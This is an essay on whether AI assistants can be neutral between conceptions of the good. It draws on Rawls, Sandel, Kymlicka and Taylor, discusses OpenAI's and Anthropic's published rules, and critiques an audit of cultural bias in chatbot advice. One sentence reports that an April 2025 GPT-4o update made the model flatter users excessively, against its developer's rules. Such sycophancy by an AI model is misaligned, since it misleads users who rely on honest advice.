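# Communitarian, feminist and agonistic critiques of neutrality in AI assistants

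## What is liberal neutrality, and what makes an AI assistant neutral?

Liberal neutrality is the principle that an authority should not favour one conception of the good life over another. A conception of the good is a person's or group's view of what makes a life worth living, such as serving God, raising a family, getting rich, or some unspoken mixture of aims. Political philosophers developed the principle for governments, mostly between the 1970s and the 1990s. A similar principle now shapes AI assistants, conversational programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. If a user asks whether abortion is wrong, an assistant will usually describe several positions without endorsing one.

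Communitarian, feminist and agonistic thinkers criticized liberal neutrality long before chatbots existed. They argue that neutrality involves commitments of its own. (Agonists regard conflict as a permanent and healthy part of politics.) If these critics are right, an assistant that gives the same neutral answers in Lagos and Lahore may be spreading one local worldview to both cities.

AI policy mostly uses "neutral" in a narrower sense. In July 2025 the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) reports that AI companies have responded by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. Those tests mostly measure political bias. An assistant could be completely fair to both American parties and still assume, on every question about marriage or faith, that the decision is the individual's,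 and many voters in both parties would not notice the assumption.

### Rawls, Dworkin and Larmore

John Rawls built the idea into a thought experiment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people choose the basic rules of their society without knowing their own class, talents or conception of the good. Someone who may turn out to be either a monk or a stockbroker has no reason to accept a state that promotes one of those lives over the other. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls revised the theory to rely on fewer philosophical claims and distinguished different meanings of neutrality. In one sense, which *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) quotes as its definition, a neutral state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is a religious or philosophical outlook that covers most of life.

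Ronald Dworkin's essay "Liberalism" (1978) starts from the premise that a government must treat the people it governs as equals. Since people disagree about how to live, officials fail to treat them as equals when they prefer one conception of the good, whether because they think it nobler or because more people hold it. Political decisions must therefore be "so far as is possible, independent of any conception of the good life". Dworkin adds that the contemplative scholar and the man watching television with a beer both have such a conception, though the second has thought about it less and might struggle to defend it.

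In *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), Charles Larmore treated neutrality as a limit on the reasons a state may use to justify its actions. The state may not promote a way of life on the ground that it is intrinsically better than others. It may still adopt policies that happen to help one way of life, provided it can justify them without that premise.

None of these philosophers wanted a state that is neutral about everything. A liberal government bans slavery even if some people's idea of the good life includes owning slaves. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neutrality, Political* explains that if equality or autonomy justifies the principle of neutrality, the principle cannot also require neutrality about those values. Liberals therefore need to distinguish principles of right, which cover what people owe each other, from conceptions of the good, among which the state stays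 neutral. Much of the later argument is about who gets to draw this distinction. It also matters for AI assistants, because a model that refuses to help build a bioweapon is not taking sides about the good life.

### Neutral in aim, in justification or in effect

An authority is neutral in aim if it does not intend to favour any conception of the good. It is neutral in justification if it can defend what it does without claiming that one conception is better than another. It would be neutral in effect only if it left every conception as easy to live by, and as likely to win followers, as before.

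Since 2019, Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, has required slaughterhouses to stun animals before killing them. Jewish authorities, and some Muslim ones, hold that stunning breaks their dietary law. Suppose the legislators wanted only to spare animals pain and defended the law on that ground. Then the law is neutral in aim, because nobody meant to burden a religion, and neutral in justification, because an argument about pain does not assume that secular lives are better than devout ones. But it is not neutral in effect, because it made it harder to keep kosher but no harder to follow a secular diet.

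Suppose some legislators had voted for the same law hoping that observant families would move away. The argument from pain would be just as good, so the law would still meet Larmore's test, but it would fail the test of aim. Conversely, a ruler who tolerates all churches equally because the ruler's own scripture commands it has a sectarian reason for the policy but is not trying to favour anyone.

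*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies these distinctions to AI. It attributes to Rawls the view that procedural neutrality (which is close to neutrality in justification), neutrality of aim and neutrality of effect cannot all hold at once. This slightly overstates what Rawls wrote. He kept a version of neutrality of aim but gave up on neutrality of effect as impracticable, because any just constitution will influence which doctrines last and which lose their followers. Joseph Raz, a critic of neutrality, made the related point that any serious political morality changes how well different ways of life do relative to one another.

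Because of this concession, critics cannot refute liberal neutrality just by showing that liberal institutions make some lives harder to lead. They have to show that a supposedly neutral authority aims to promote a conception of the good, or that its justification depends on one. Similarly, evidence that an assistant's answers nudge devout users toward secular ways of thinking would be serious, but on its own it would show only that the assistant is not neutral in its effects.

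### Why liberals want neutrality

The liberal case for neutrality starts from the fact that people persistently disagree about what makes a life good. Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* that even thoughtful, honest people continue to disagree because the evidence is complicated, they weigh the same considerations differently, and different experiences shape their judgments. On this view, a Buddhist and an atheist could argue for a lifetime and still disagree without either being stupid or in bad faith.

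The other half of the case for neutrality concerns power. A state taxes and imprisons people who never agreed to its rules, and liberals hold that it owes each of them a justification they could accept. This rules out "because the Church teaches it", which an atheist could not accept, and "because religion is a comforting illusion", which a believer could not. Larmore compared this to a conversation in which two people who respect each other cannot settle a disagreement but still have to decide something together, so they reason from what they share. *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012) recommends starting with the worries that made people want neutrality and looking for a principle of political justification that answers them, before asking what "neutral" means in the abstract.

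That is good advice for AI too. Whether an assistant should be neutral depends on whether those worries apply to it, which depends on how it produces its answers.

### Where an assistant's default comes from

An assistant's default is how it answers when the user has not asked for a particular perspective. This default has several sources, and nobody decides on all of them.

The first source is the text that a developer uses to train a language model. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web, so it tends to talk about divorce or filial duty in ways that are common in that collection. People who wrote more, in the languages that the developer gathered more of, have more influence on how the model talks.

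Next comes post-training, in which the developer shapes how the model answers. In the classic method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model predicts people would prefer. If the raters like answers that lay out options and avoid preaching, the assistant learns to answer that way. The raters work from instructions, and OpenAI meant the rules it first published in 2024, in *Introducing the Model Spec*, partly as guidelines for them.

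Written principles can also enter training more directly. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution to produce synthetic data (training text that a model writes) and to rank responses. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content "directly shapes Claude’s behavior".

Finally, the company that deploys the model gives it instructions. A bank or a Catholic publisher can build a product on the same model and put its own text before every conversation, usually where the user can't see it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, the deploying company's instructions, the user's instructions, and lastly guidelines, which even a hint from context can override. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates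 Its Model Spec* (2026), the October 2026 revision left this ranking fundamentally unchanged.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's current rules date from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out the five values they are based on: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two parts of the document concern neutrality.

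The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec made objectivity a default, through a rule called "Assume an objective point of view". *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* lists this rule at user level, which means that a user or a deploying company could set it aside, but only by explicit instruction. OpenAI explained in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its announcement of that version, that it did not want its models to steer users with an agenda. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that the 2026 rules keep objectivity as a strong default. Under these rules, people may explicitly ask for a viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing at their preferences.

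Having no agenda is neutrality of aim. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection under which the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a person wants. If a user's history makes it obvious that she is an observant Catholic, the model might therefore fit its answers to her job and her family. Oddly, though, because of the ban on guessing, it might still answer a question about IVF objectively until she asks for a Catholic answer.

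The other part concerns agency. OpenAI wants the model to warn a user about overlooked consequences, for instance before an angry email goes out, and then let the user decide. According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". This is again neutrality of aim, applied to one person's life. But OpenAI also gives the model a positive goal, which Newsroom America summarises as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". That goal could be a principle of right, which a neutral authority may promote, or a conception of the good on which people live best when they choose deliberately. A Rawlsian would try to defend the first reading, and communitarians have spent decades arguing for the second.

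OpenAI also removed some ideals. Mowshowitz notes that the sections in which OpenAI told the model to love humanity and be curious are no longer there as such. OpenAI described the cuts as retiring style guidance, but Mowshowitz thinks they were a mistake because loving humanity is not a style. The cuts make some sense from the standpoint of liberal neutrality, since not every tradition ranks curiosity highly as an ideal of character.

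Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 comes closer to neutrality of justification. It says that on contested political and moral questions Claude should by default give balanced information, use neutral wording and not volunteer its own opinion, and it compares this role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. This reticence applies mainly where informed and reasonable people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and it does not apply to settled facts. The threshold is close to Rawls's, under which an authority should hold back where people reasonably disagree. On autonomy, Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own purview and to reach conclusions by their own reasoning.

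Neither company promises neutrality of effect, and Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, gives a reason why none should. A machine trained to have no effect on anyone's beliefs would have to lie to people who were about to change their minds. Stray proposes measuring neutrality by how people judge an answer. As many people as possible on each side should say that it fairly includes their perspective, and the same share of each side should approve of it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* develops a similar definition and tests it in a large user study. The study found that people who disagree strongly about an issue often agree about which answers are good. This is encouraging for people who want to build a fair assistant, but it does less to answer the critics, who suspect that both sides of a familiar debate may share an assumption that a third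 party would reject.

Published rules are also only statements of intent. *SpecEval* (2025) points to significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do, such as the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively, against OpenAI's own rules.

### An adviser is not a state

Rawls, Dworkin and Larmore were writing about states. An AI assistant is a private product that gives advice. It cannot fine or jail anyone, and users who dislike its answers can stop using it or switch to a competitor. Rawls did not ask churches, universities or clubs to be neutral, and a newspaper does no wrong by taking a Catholic viewpoint. So the main liberal argument, that coercive power needs a justification everyone can accept, does not apply directly to ChatGPT. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* holds that the abstract principles about whether neutrality is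 possible and desirable also apply to private developers, but extending them from states to developers needs an argument.

The best available argument is that an adviser influences people by how it frames their choices. Suppose a woman asks whether to turn down a job abroad so that she can look after her father, and the answer opens with her career goals and lists her father's care under "constraints". The answer contains nothing false and leaves her free to choose, but it treats her career as the goal and her father's care as an obstacle. Someone raised to think of filial duty as the goal would have framed it the other way round. Every adviser frames a decision when choosing which options to list and which considerations to count as reasons. Human advisers differ from one another, however, whereas one model may give much the same framing to millions of people. Stray expects such machines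 to become the main way people learn about their political world.

OpenAI gives deploying companies wide latitude on the theory that overly restrictive ones will be "less competitive in an open market". Competition may well discourage restrictions that users notice, but people rarely leave a product over a framing they have not noticed. In the same document, OpenAI also expects AI to become a foundational technology "analogous to basic internet infrastructure", and the closer AI comes to that, the weaker the comparison with a Catholic newspaper. It seems fair to conclude that an assistant has a weaker duty of neutrality than a government, but that the influence of its defaults still deserves scrutiny.

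### Three charges

Communitarians such as Michael Sandel and Alasdair MacIntyre argue that neutrality wrongly assumes that people can reason from outside every attachment and tradition and choose among them. Feminist critics, many of them care ethicists, object that treating people impartially as separate individuals overlooks how much they depend on one another, and so leaves unequal relationships unchanged. Chantal Mouffe and other agonists object on political grounds that when an authority presents its own order as neutral and open to all reasonable people, it hides the power that set up that order and makes real opposition look unreasonable.

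## How does Sandel argue that neutrality presupposes a particular kind of person?

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, made the best-known communitarian case against neutrality in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982). He argued that liberals can defend a state that is neutral between ways of life only if they assume a certain picture of what a person is, and that this picture leaves out much of people's moral experience. He gave a shorter version in "The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self" (1984), which Farrelly reprints in *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004). In the 1990s he developed a second argument, which doesn't depend on a theory of the person, about what a government does when it declines to take a position on a moral question.

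### The unencumbered self

Liberals such as Rawls hold that the right is prior to the good. Sandel (1994), in a review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, separates two meanings of this phrase. It can mean that certain rights outweigh the general welfare, so a government may not jail an innocent man to calm a crowd. It can also mean that the justification for those rights does not depend on any conception of the good. Sandel disputes only the second claim, neutrality of justification.

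Liberals who do not base rights on what is good for people need another basis for them, and Sandel traces theirs to Kant. People want different things, and even happiness means different things to different people, so a principle that served some people's ends would impose those ends on everyone else. But everyone can choose, so a principle that respects the capacity to choose seems to favour nobody. To make this work, Kant had to place the choosing subject outside the world of experience. Rawls wanted Kant's moral conclusions without this metaphysics, so he replaced it with his thought experiment about choosing in ignorance.

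Sandel objects that the thought experiment can guide real people only if the things they forget in it are not essential to who they are. He finds this assumption in *A Theory of Justice*, where Rawls writes that "the self is prior to the ends which are affirmed by it". Sandel calls a person conceived this way an unencumbered self. Such a person may find it unpleasant to lose an aim or attachment, but remains the same person without it. Unencumbered selves can join a community to cooperate with others, but they cannot belong to what Sandel calls a constitutive community, which makes its members who they are.

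Sandel first uses this picture against Rawls's theory. Rawls's difference principle permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Rawls defends it partly by arguing that talents are a matter of luck, so nobody deserves them and society may treat them as a common asset. Sandel replies that even if my talents are mine only by accident, it does not follow that they belong to society. To show that they do, Rawls needs a group whose members already owe each other something before they choose anything, and unencumbered selves cannot form such a group. This is a good objection to the difference principle but a weaker one to neutrality, because a libertarian who opposes sharing the proceeds of talent could accept it and still want a neutral state.

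### Loyalties that nobody chose

Sandel's other, broader argument starts from obligations of solidarity and religious duties, which people commonly recognize without ever having agreed to them. A man visits his brother in prison every month and, if someone asks why, says "he's my brother". If he were an unencumbered self, he would either owe this visit to any prisoner or have taken on the duty voluntarily, but he gave neither reason. Sandel says that such obligations are hard to dismiss as confusion and hard to explain if people are bound only by what they choose, though he doesn't claim to prove that they are real. A liberal could still try to explain them, perhaps as debts of gratitude, but the man would probably not recognize that as his reason.

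If Sandel is right, the neutral framework favours people who think of their lives as a series of choices. Others can still live as they like, but they have to describe their lives in those terms.

Sandel does not think a community's customs decide what its members owe, which is why he resists the label "communitarian". In the 1994 review he called the label misleading because it suggests that rights should rest on whatever values prevail in a community at a given time. He repeats the complaint in the *Preface to the Second Edition* (1998) of his first book and adds that he does not always find himself on the communitarian side. He thinks the case for a right depends on the moral importance of the ends it serves, and a community can be wrong about those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Communitarianism* records that he uses "republican" instead, after the tradition in which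 freedom means sharing in self-government. It also quotes MacIntyre's 1991 statement, "I am not and never have been a communitarian". MacIntyre's reason was different. He took communitarians to be hoping that the modern state could embody a shared vision of the good, and he thought the state was the wrong institution for that.

Sandel is still called a communitarian, but his reason for rejecting the label implies that an assistant that simply repeated the majority morality of the user's country would not satisfy him either.

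### Kymlicka: any commitment, but not all at once

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian liberal, replied that Sandel had misread what liberals need. Cohen (1998), in *A Defense of ‘Strong Voluntarism’*, quotes the central claim that "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination". For example, a woman who wonders whether to leave her church reasons from her honesty and her love for her children, without first setting aside all her attachments. In another year, she might question one of those while relying on her faith. She is always comparing one possible life full of commitments with another. Rawls later called this reply satisfactory.

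This reply answers the charge that liberals believe in a self with no ends at all, but Cohen, himself a liberal, thinks it stops too early. He argues that if people can step back from each of their ends, then their identity lies in being able to choose, not in any of those ends. In his view, Sandel described liberalism more or less correctly and was wrong only to object to it. People with an abusive father need to be able to discount that relationship, and a tie that someone could reject but decides to keep may be more genuine than one they merely find themselves with.

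The example of the abusive father is a difficulty for anyone who says that family ties make us who we are. Sandel can answer that people revise their understanding of their attachments by reflecting on them, though he describes this as discovering who they are rather than choosing new ends. But this answer brings his position fairly close to Kymlicka's.

Kymlicka's claim that people are able to reconsider their commitments still leaves open how often they should do so and who should prompt them. Cohen suggests that a married couple who never consider divorce might benefit from considering it, since a happy couple would reaffirm their love and an unhappy one might separate and live better. But a couple who believe that marriage is indissoluble may think that keeping divorce under review already weakens the vow. An adviser who routinely raises the option is acting on Cohen's view of marriage,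 whereas Kymlicka's reply requires only that the couple be able to raise it themselves.

### Taylor on where choosers come from

Charles Taylor, in *Atomism* (1979), asked what people need in order to have this ability. By atomism he meant the family of views, descended from seventeenth-century social contract theories, on which individuals come first and society is something they set up for their own purposes. His main target was the libertarian Robert Nozick, who treated individual rights as basic and any duty to belong to a society as needing further justification.

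Taylor argues that humans have rights that stones lack because humans have capacities that deserve respect, such as the capacity to choose how to live. Anyone who values this capacity must also think it good for people to develop it. Nobody develops it alone, because it takes language, an upbringing, schools, laws, and a culture in which people argue about how to live. So those who claim the right to choose also have an obligation to help sustain such a society, and they cannot treat that obligation as optional.

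This argument works well against Nozick but less well against Rawls, who can agree that a just society has to educate its citizens. It also does not show that the state must rank ways of life, since a government could pay for schools and protect public argument without doing so. Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, argues that critics who accuse the liberal state of a bias towards individualistic lives have misinterpreted liberal theory, though he grants that they raised important questions about state, society and culture that both sides had ignored.

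Taylor's point also applies to advice. If people learn to deliberate by arguing with parents, friends and teachers, an assistant that replaced many of those arguments could weaken its users' capacity to choose, even if every answer respected that capacity. To detect this, researchers would need to follow users over several years rather than just read the answers.

### Rawls: a picture of the citizen only

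Rawls (1985), in *Justice as Fairness*, denied that his theory contained any doctrine about the nature of the self. People can reason as if they did not know their religion without believing that it is inessential to them, just as they can play Monopoly without believing that they are landlords. They set their religion aside because it should not bias the rules in their favour. In a footnote, Rawls says that Sandel was mistaken to find a self without attributes in the theory.

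Rawls then distinguishes a person's public identity, as a citizen, from the rest of their identity. When Saul of Tarsus became Paul the Apostle, his deepest aims changed, and we might well say he was a different man. A modern citizen who converts keeps the same property and basic rights. This is all Rawls means by calling citizens independent of their ends. In the rest of life, he says, people may find it unthinkable to see themselves apart from their faith or their family. He also says liberals should not hold up autonomy as an ideal for the whole of life, because liberalism would then become "but another sectarian doctrine".

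Rawls's reply is a strong one for governments. A state can let people leave a religion without losing their vote, and it needs no theory of the self to do so. But the reply treats people as free choosers only on questions of political justice, and people also ask AI assistants about their marriages, their parents and their prayers. Rawls said that people need not see themselves as independent of their attachments in those matters. A developer therefore cannot use his reply to defend an assistant that treats its users as detached choosers when it gives personal advice.

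Sandel was not satisfied even in the case of the state. In the 1994 review he points out that believers must still present themselves as unencumbered when they make political claims. One nurse might ask for Saturdays off because God commands rest, and another because she likes football. From Rawls's political standpoint, according to Sandel, each simply wants Saturdays off, which makes it hard to say why the law should give conscience special respect. Rawls's answer appeals to the depth of religious disagreement. The case for neutrality then depends on the value of setting disagreements aside rather than on the nature of persons, and Sandel's second argument addresses that value.

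### Lincoln, Douglas and abortion

Bracketing a moral question means setting it aside for political purposes. Sandel's *Democracy's Discontent* (1996) describes the United States as a procedural republic, a state that puts fair procedures ahead of any particular ends. Sandel finds the same idea of freedom, as the ability to choose for oneself, in both parties. Republicans object that taxes for welfare take away people's choice about how to use their own money, while Democrats defend welfare on the grounds that people in desperate need are not free to choose.

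Sandel argues that whether it is reasonable to bracket a question depends partly on the correct answer to it. Many liberals say that the government should take no position on when human life begins and should let each woman decide about abortion. In the 1994 review, Sandel replies that if the Catholic Church is right that a fetus is a person from conception, abortion is morally equivalent to murder, and a defender of bracketing must explain why toleration and women's equality outweigh some 1.5 million deaths a year. Bracketing is therefore reasonable only if the Catholic doctrine is false, or at least probably false. Sandel believes one can show that an early abortion differs morally from killing a child. He wants supporters of abortion rights to argue for that difference openly rather than claim to take no side.

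Sandel's other example comes from the 1858 Senate campaign debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted the federal government to be neutral about slavery and let the settlers of each territory decide. He said he did not care whether they voted slavery "up or down", and argued that only agreeing to disagree could hold the country together. Lincoln replied that only someone who saw nothing wrong in slavery could be indifferent to the result. If slavery is wrong, he said, Douglas "cannot say people have a right to do wrong". First Things' *Lincoln Lost, Douglas Won* takes up Sandel's portrait of Douglas as the embodiment of the procedural republic and asks whether Douglas's approach has prevailed in modern America.

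Liberals can respond that slavery is a question of right, so Douglas was wrong to bracket it. Rawls treats the rejection of slavery as a fixed point that any acceptable theory of justice must accommodate. Sandel answers that this is easy to say after the Civil War and the civil rights movement. Under the Constitution in 1858, three-fifths of the enslaved population counted toward seats in Congress, and the Supreme Court had recently ruled that African Americans were not citizens. A liberal who relied only on the ideas in that public culture would have struggled to explain why Lincoln was right.

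Sandel seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. Classifying slavery as a question of right requires already accepting that enslaved people have the same claims as everyone else, and in 1858 that was in dispute. Similarly, someone who treats abortion as a matter for the woman's own conscience has already decided that the fetus has no comparable claim. But the argument depends on a dispute about who has claims on whom. Two people who disagree about whether to spend Sundays in church or fishing have no such dispute, so an authority that stays out of their disagreement presupposes far less.

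In his 1994 review, Sandel also questions why Rawls treats disagreements about justice differently from disagreements about the good. Rawls asks the state to be neutral where reasonable people disagree about the good, but not between his own theory of economic justice and Nozick's, because he thinks that on reflection the arguments for his theory are stronger. Sandel agrees that they are stronger, but asks why reflection could not also settle some disputes about the good. For example, some people condemn homosexuality because it cannot lead to procreation, but the same reasoning would condemn sex between infertile spouses. If arguments like this can succeed, somebody has to judge which moral disagreements are reasonable and which merely persist. Anthropic faces the same problem, because whoever applies its test of reasonable disagreement to a question has to make a moral judgment before Claude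 can be neutral about it.

### When the argument applies to an assistant

Sandel's argument about the person applies to an assistant if its default answers regularly turn obligations into preferences. Suppose a man writes that his mother wants him to move back to Manila and that a son owes her this. If the assistant asks what he wants from life and then suggests setting boundaries, it has replaced his question with a different one. It would still be addressing his question if it helped him work out how much a son owes and mentioned that he is free to refuse. One bad answer would prove little. The pattern would have to appear across many topics, even when users have said that they regard themselves as bound. Kymlicka's reply defends helping people question a commitment when they ask for help, but it does not justify raising the question unprompted.

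The bracketing argument applies if an assistant declines to take a position and then draws a conclusion only one side could accept. An assistant can report what Catholics and their opponents believe about the fetus without taking a side, and it can add, where true, that the law leaves the decision to the woman. But if it tells her that abortion is a personal decision and therefore hers to make, it has taken a side, because Catholics deny that the decision is personal in that sense.

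## Do chatbots turn moral questions into matters of personal choice?

An engineer in Hamburg has frail parents in Chengdu. They have asked him, their only son, to come home and look after them, and he asks an assistant what he should do.

One possible answer starts with what he wants from the next ten years. It includes advice to weigh his career against the guilt he might feel and to look into paid carers, and a reminder that only he can decide what is right for him. Another starts with what he owes his parents. It raises the questions of whether he ever promised to return, whether money and long visits would be enough, and whether his duties to his own children come first. It also raises the possibility that his parents are asking for more than a son owes them.

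Both answers leave the decision to him, but they treat his parents' need differently. In the first, it counts only through his own wants and feelings, so a son who expected to feel no guilt might have no reason to go home. In the second, he would owe them just as much whether he felt guilty or not. People who disagree about how to live often disagree about whether obligations depend on a person's wants and feelings, so the first answer isn't neutral. The second isn't either, because someone who thinks grown children owe their parents nothing would object to its starting point. An assistant can avoid the problem when the user's words show which question he is asking. Otherwise it has to start with one of them, and an assistant that nearly always started with the first would be treating its users as something like Sandel's unencumbered selves.

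This disagreement exists within East Asia as well as between East and West. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, which compares attitudes in dozens of countries, asked people between 2017 and 2022 whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. In China 98% agreed, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a page in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network. IHSN's results for Germany and South Korea show 48% and 58% agreeing, which puts South Koreans much closer to Germans than to the Chinese. An assistant that treated the care of parents as a personal choice would misread the views of almost everyone in China and about half of Germans.

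### An audit of ten dilemmas

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested how three assistants current in early 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answer questions like the engineer's. Each received ten personal dilemmas ending with "What should I do?" In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents struggle at home. In another, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. Others concern an arranged match without emotional connection, an unhappy marriage with young children, and a manager making a costly mistake.

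The audit covered the United States and nine other countries: Nigeria, India, China, Russia, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Germany and Japan. For each of the nine, Jeripity Venkata posed every dilemma in three ways: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. The American version, in English with no country named, served as the baseline. This made 28 versions of each dilemma and 840 answers in all.

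Two other AI models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, then scored every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 meaning balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores and subtracted the relevant country's World Values Survey figure, rescaled to the same range. A positive result is supposed to mean that the advice was more individualist than the people of that country are.

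The average gap was +0.76. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude (+0.89) had similar gaps, while Gemini's was smaller (+0.46). Nigeria had the largest gap (+1.85), and India's was +0.82. Japan was the only country with a negative gap (−0.43), and Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded. The gap was widest for women's careers after marriage (+1.85), followed by arranged marriage (+1.78) and unhappy marriage (+1.44). The dilemma about the manager had a negative gap (−0.26) because the models tended to advise caution. Jeripity Venkata calls this deference and suggests that the models learned it from human-resources guides and management forums. The advice may also reflect the employee's self-interest, since the employee in the dilemma says that speaking up could damage their career.

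The models' advice varied with the user's stated country. It averaged 4.05 when users wrote in Spanish without naming a country and 3.52 when they added that they were from Mexico. Language had a separate effect, but it was smaller and less consistent. When users named their country, Claude was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English, Gemini was slightly more individualist, and GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference.

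### What the gap measures

Jeripity Venkata explains the subtraction with an Indian example. Suppose a model's advice to the woman whose husband wants her to stop working scores 3.9. The example gives India's survey figure as 2.08, so the gap is 1.82. But 2.08 is India's average over all five survey questions in the audit. The audit's appendix lists India's figure for this dilemma as 1.00, which would make the gap 2.9. The results for whole countries fit the appendix, so this slip probably affects only the example.

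The subtraction is harder to defend. A 3 from the judges means that the advice balanced the individual against the group, while a 3 from the survey means that a country's average answer to some question fell in the middle of a rescaled range. There is no reason to think these are the same amount of individualism, any more than 20 degrees Celsius is the same temperature as 20 degrees Fahrenheit. The advice to Indian users averaged about 3.04, which is balanced on the judges' scale, and India has a gap of +0.82 only because its survey figures average 2.22. The advice to Japanese users was clearly more individualist, averaging about 3.68, but it appears as a collectivist bias because Japan's survey figures average 4.11. On four of the ten dilemmas Japan's figure is 5.00, the top of the scale, so no advice could have scored higher.

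The survey questions are also a poor match for the dilemmas. Jeripity Venkata uses attitudes to divorce as a stand-in for views on arranged marriage, though plenty of people accept divorce and still want their parents to find them a spouse. More seriously, most of the question numbers in the audit don't match their labels. In the World Values Survey questionnaire, the number that the audit labels "divorce" refers to a question about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. The number for "gender" refers to confidence in universities, the one for "authority" to confidence in the government, and the one for "obedience" to whether men make better business executives than women. Only the question about religion matches its label.

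This could be a harmless labelling mistake, but the figures fit the questionnaire better than the labels. The audit rates Indians as slightly more individualist than Americans under "divorce" and Germans as more traditional than Nigerians under "gender", and both results would be surprising if the labels were right. Japan's score of 5.00 for "divorce" makes more sense as a result about authority, since 81% of Japanese respondents in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) said that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing. So the +1.85 for women's careers seems to compare advice about a wife's job with public confidence in universities. The audit omits the survey's question about caring for parents, which would have suited the eldest child's dilemma.

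If so, none of the gaps, including the headline figure of +0.76, measures how far the advice departs from local opinion. Jeripity Venkata may still be right that Japan is less bound by family duty than its reputation suggests. Dentsu Institute's *9 Distinctive Trends in Japan* (2021), based on the same wave of the survey, reports that Japanese respondents consider family important but have a low sense of duty to provide long-term care for their parents. But advice that scores 3.68 hardly shows that the models treat Japanese users as dutiful traditionalists.

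The judges' scores do not depend on the survey, and they still show a lean. They average about 3.8 over the 840 answers and are above 3 for every country, though only barely for India. Calculated from the published gaps, the average scores were about 4.3 for advice on women's careers, 4.2 on arranged marriage and 3.1 on challenging the manager. These measurements are rough. The two judges' scores correlate at 0.575, so one judge's scores account for only about a third of the variation in the other's. The instructions also gave each user's country, so the judges may have scored the same advice differently for an Indian and a German. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the judges could share the bias of the models they scored and recommends that native speakers check a sample.

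### A verdict is not a framing

The scores measure which way an assistant's advice leans, so even perfect ones would not fully answer the communitarian criticism, which concerns the reasons the assistant recognises. An assistant could tell the engineer that he has a real duty to his parents and that regular money and visits would fulfil it. A judge might well call this advice individualist because he stays in Hamburg, even though it takes the duty seriously. Another assistant could tell him to go home because he would regret missing his parents' last years. That advice sounds collectivist, but it appeals to his own future feelings rather than to his parents' claim on him.

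Some of the dilemmas make this confusion more likely. In one, a doctor has recommended therapy to someone with severe anxiety, and the family objects because outsiders might find out. Advising this person to see the therapist counts as siding with the individual, but a grandmother with strict views on filial duty might give the same advice. In another, the user has discovered that a relative is seriously harming people outside the family. Someone who reports the relative goes against the family for the victims' sake, not for personal fulfilment.

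The audit's closest measure of framing is a separate score for autonomy, on which the models averaged about 4.6 out of 5. Jeripity Venkata takes this to mean that the models build their answers around the user's personal choice and wellbeing whatever the dilemma. If that is right, it is what Sandel's argument would lead us to expect. But DeepSeek-V3 was the only scorer, and its instructions did not explain what a high autonomy score meant. A high score could reflect answers that treat duties as preferences, or answers that discuss the duties properly and then remind users that they are free to decide. Liberals and many communitarians would accept the second kind.

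A perfect match with public opinion would not make the advice good either, as Sandel would agree. If most people in a country thought that wives should give up their jobs, an assistant could infer what pressure the woman is likely to face, but not what she ought to do. She may also disagree with the majority, which could be why she is asking.

### What Claude does in ordinary conversations

Tests with invented dilemmas also don't show how assistants behave when real people bring their own problems. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, sampled 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgment more than facts. The researchers defined values broadly, as any normative consideration that seemed to shape a response. To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations and labelled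 the values in Claude's replies.

*Values in the Wild* found 3,307 different values in Claude's conversations. The most common were helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Jeripity Venkata says this research shows that Claude emphasises personal autonomy and individual enablement in about 35% of exchanges, but autonomy is not among the ten most common values. Those are closer to the qualities expected of an office assistant. Filial piety is among the thousands of values that appeared only rarely.

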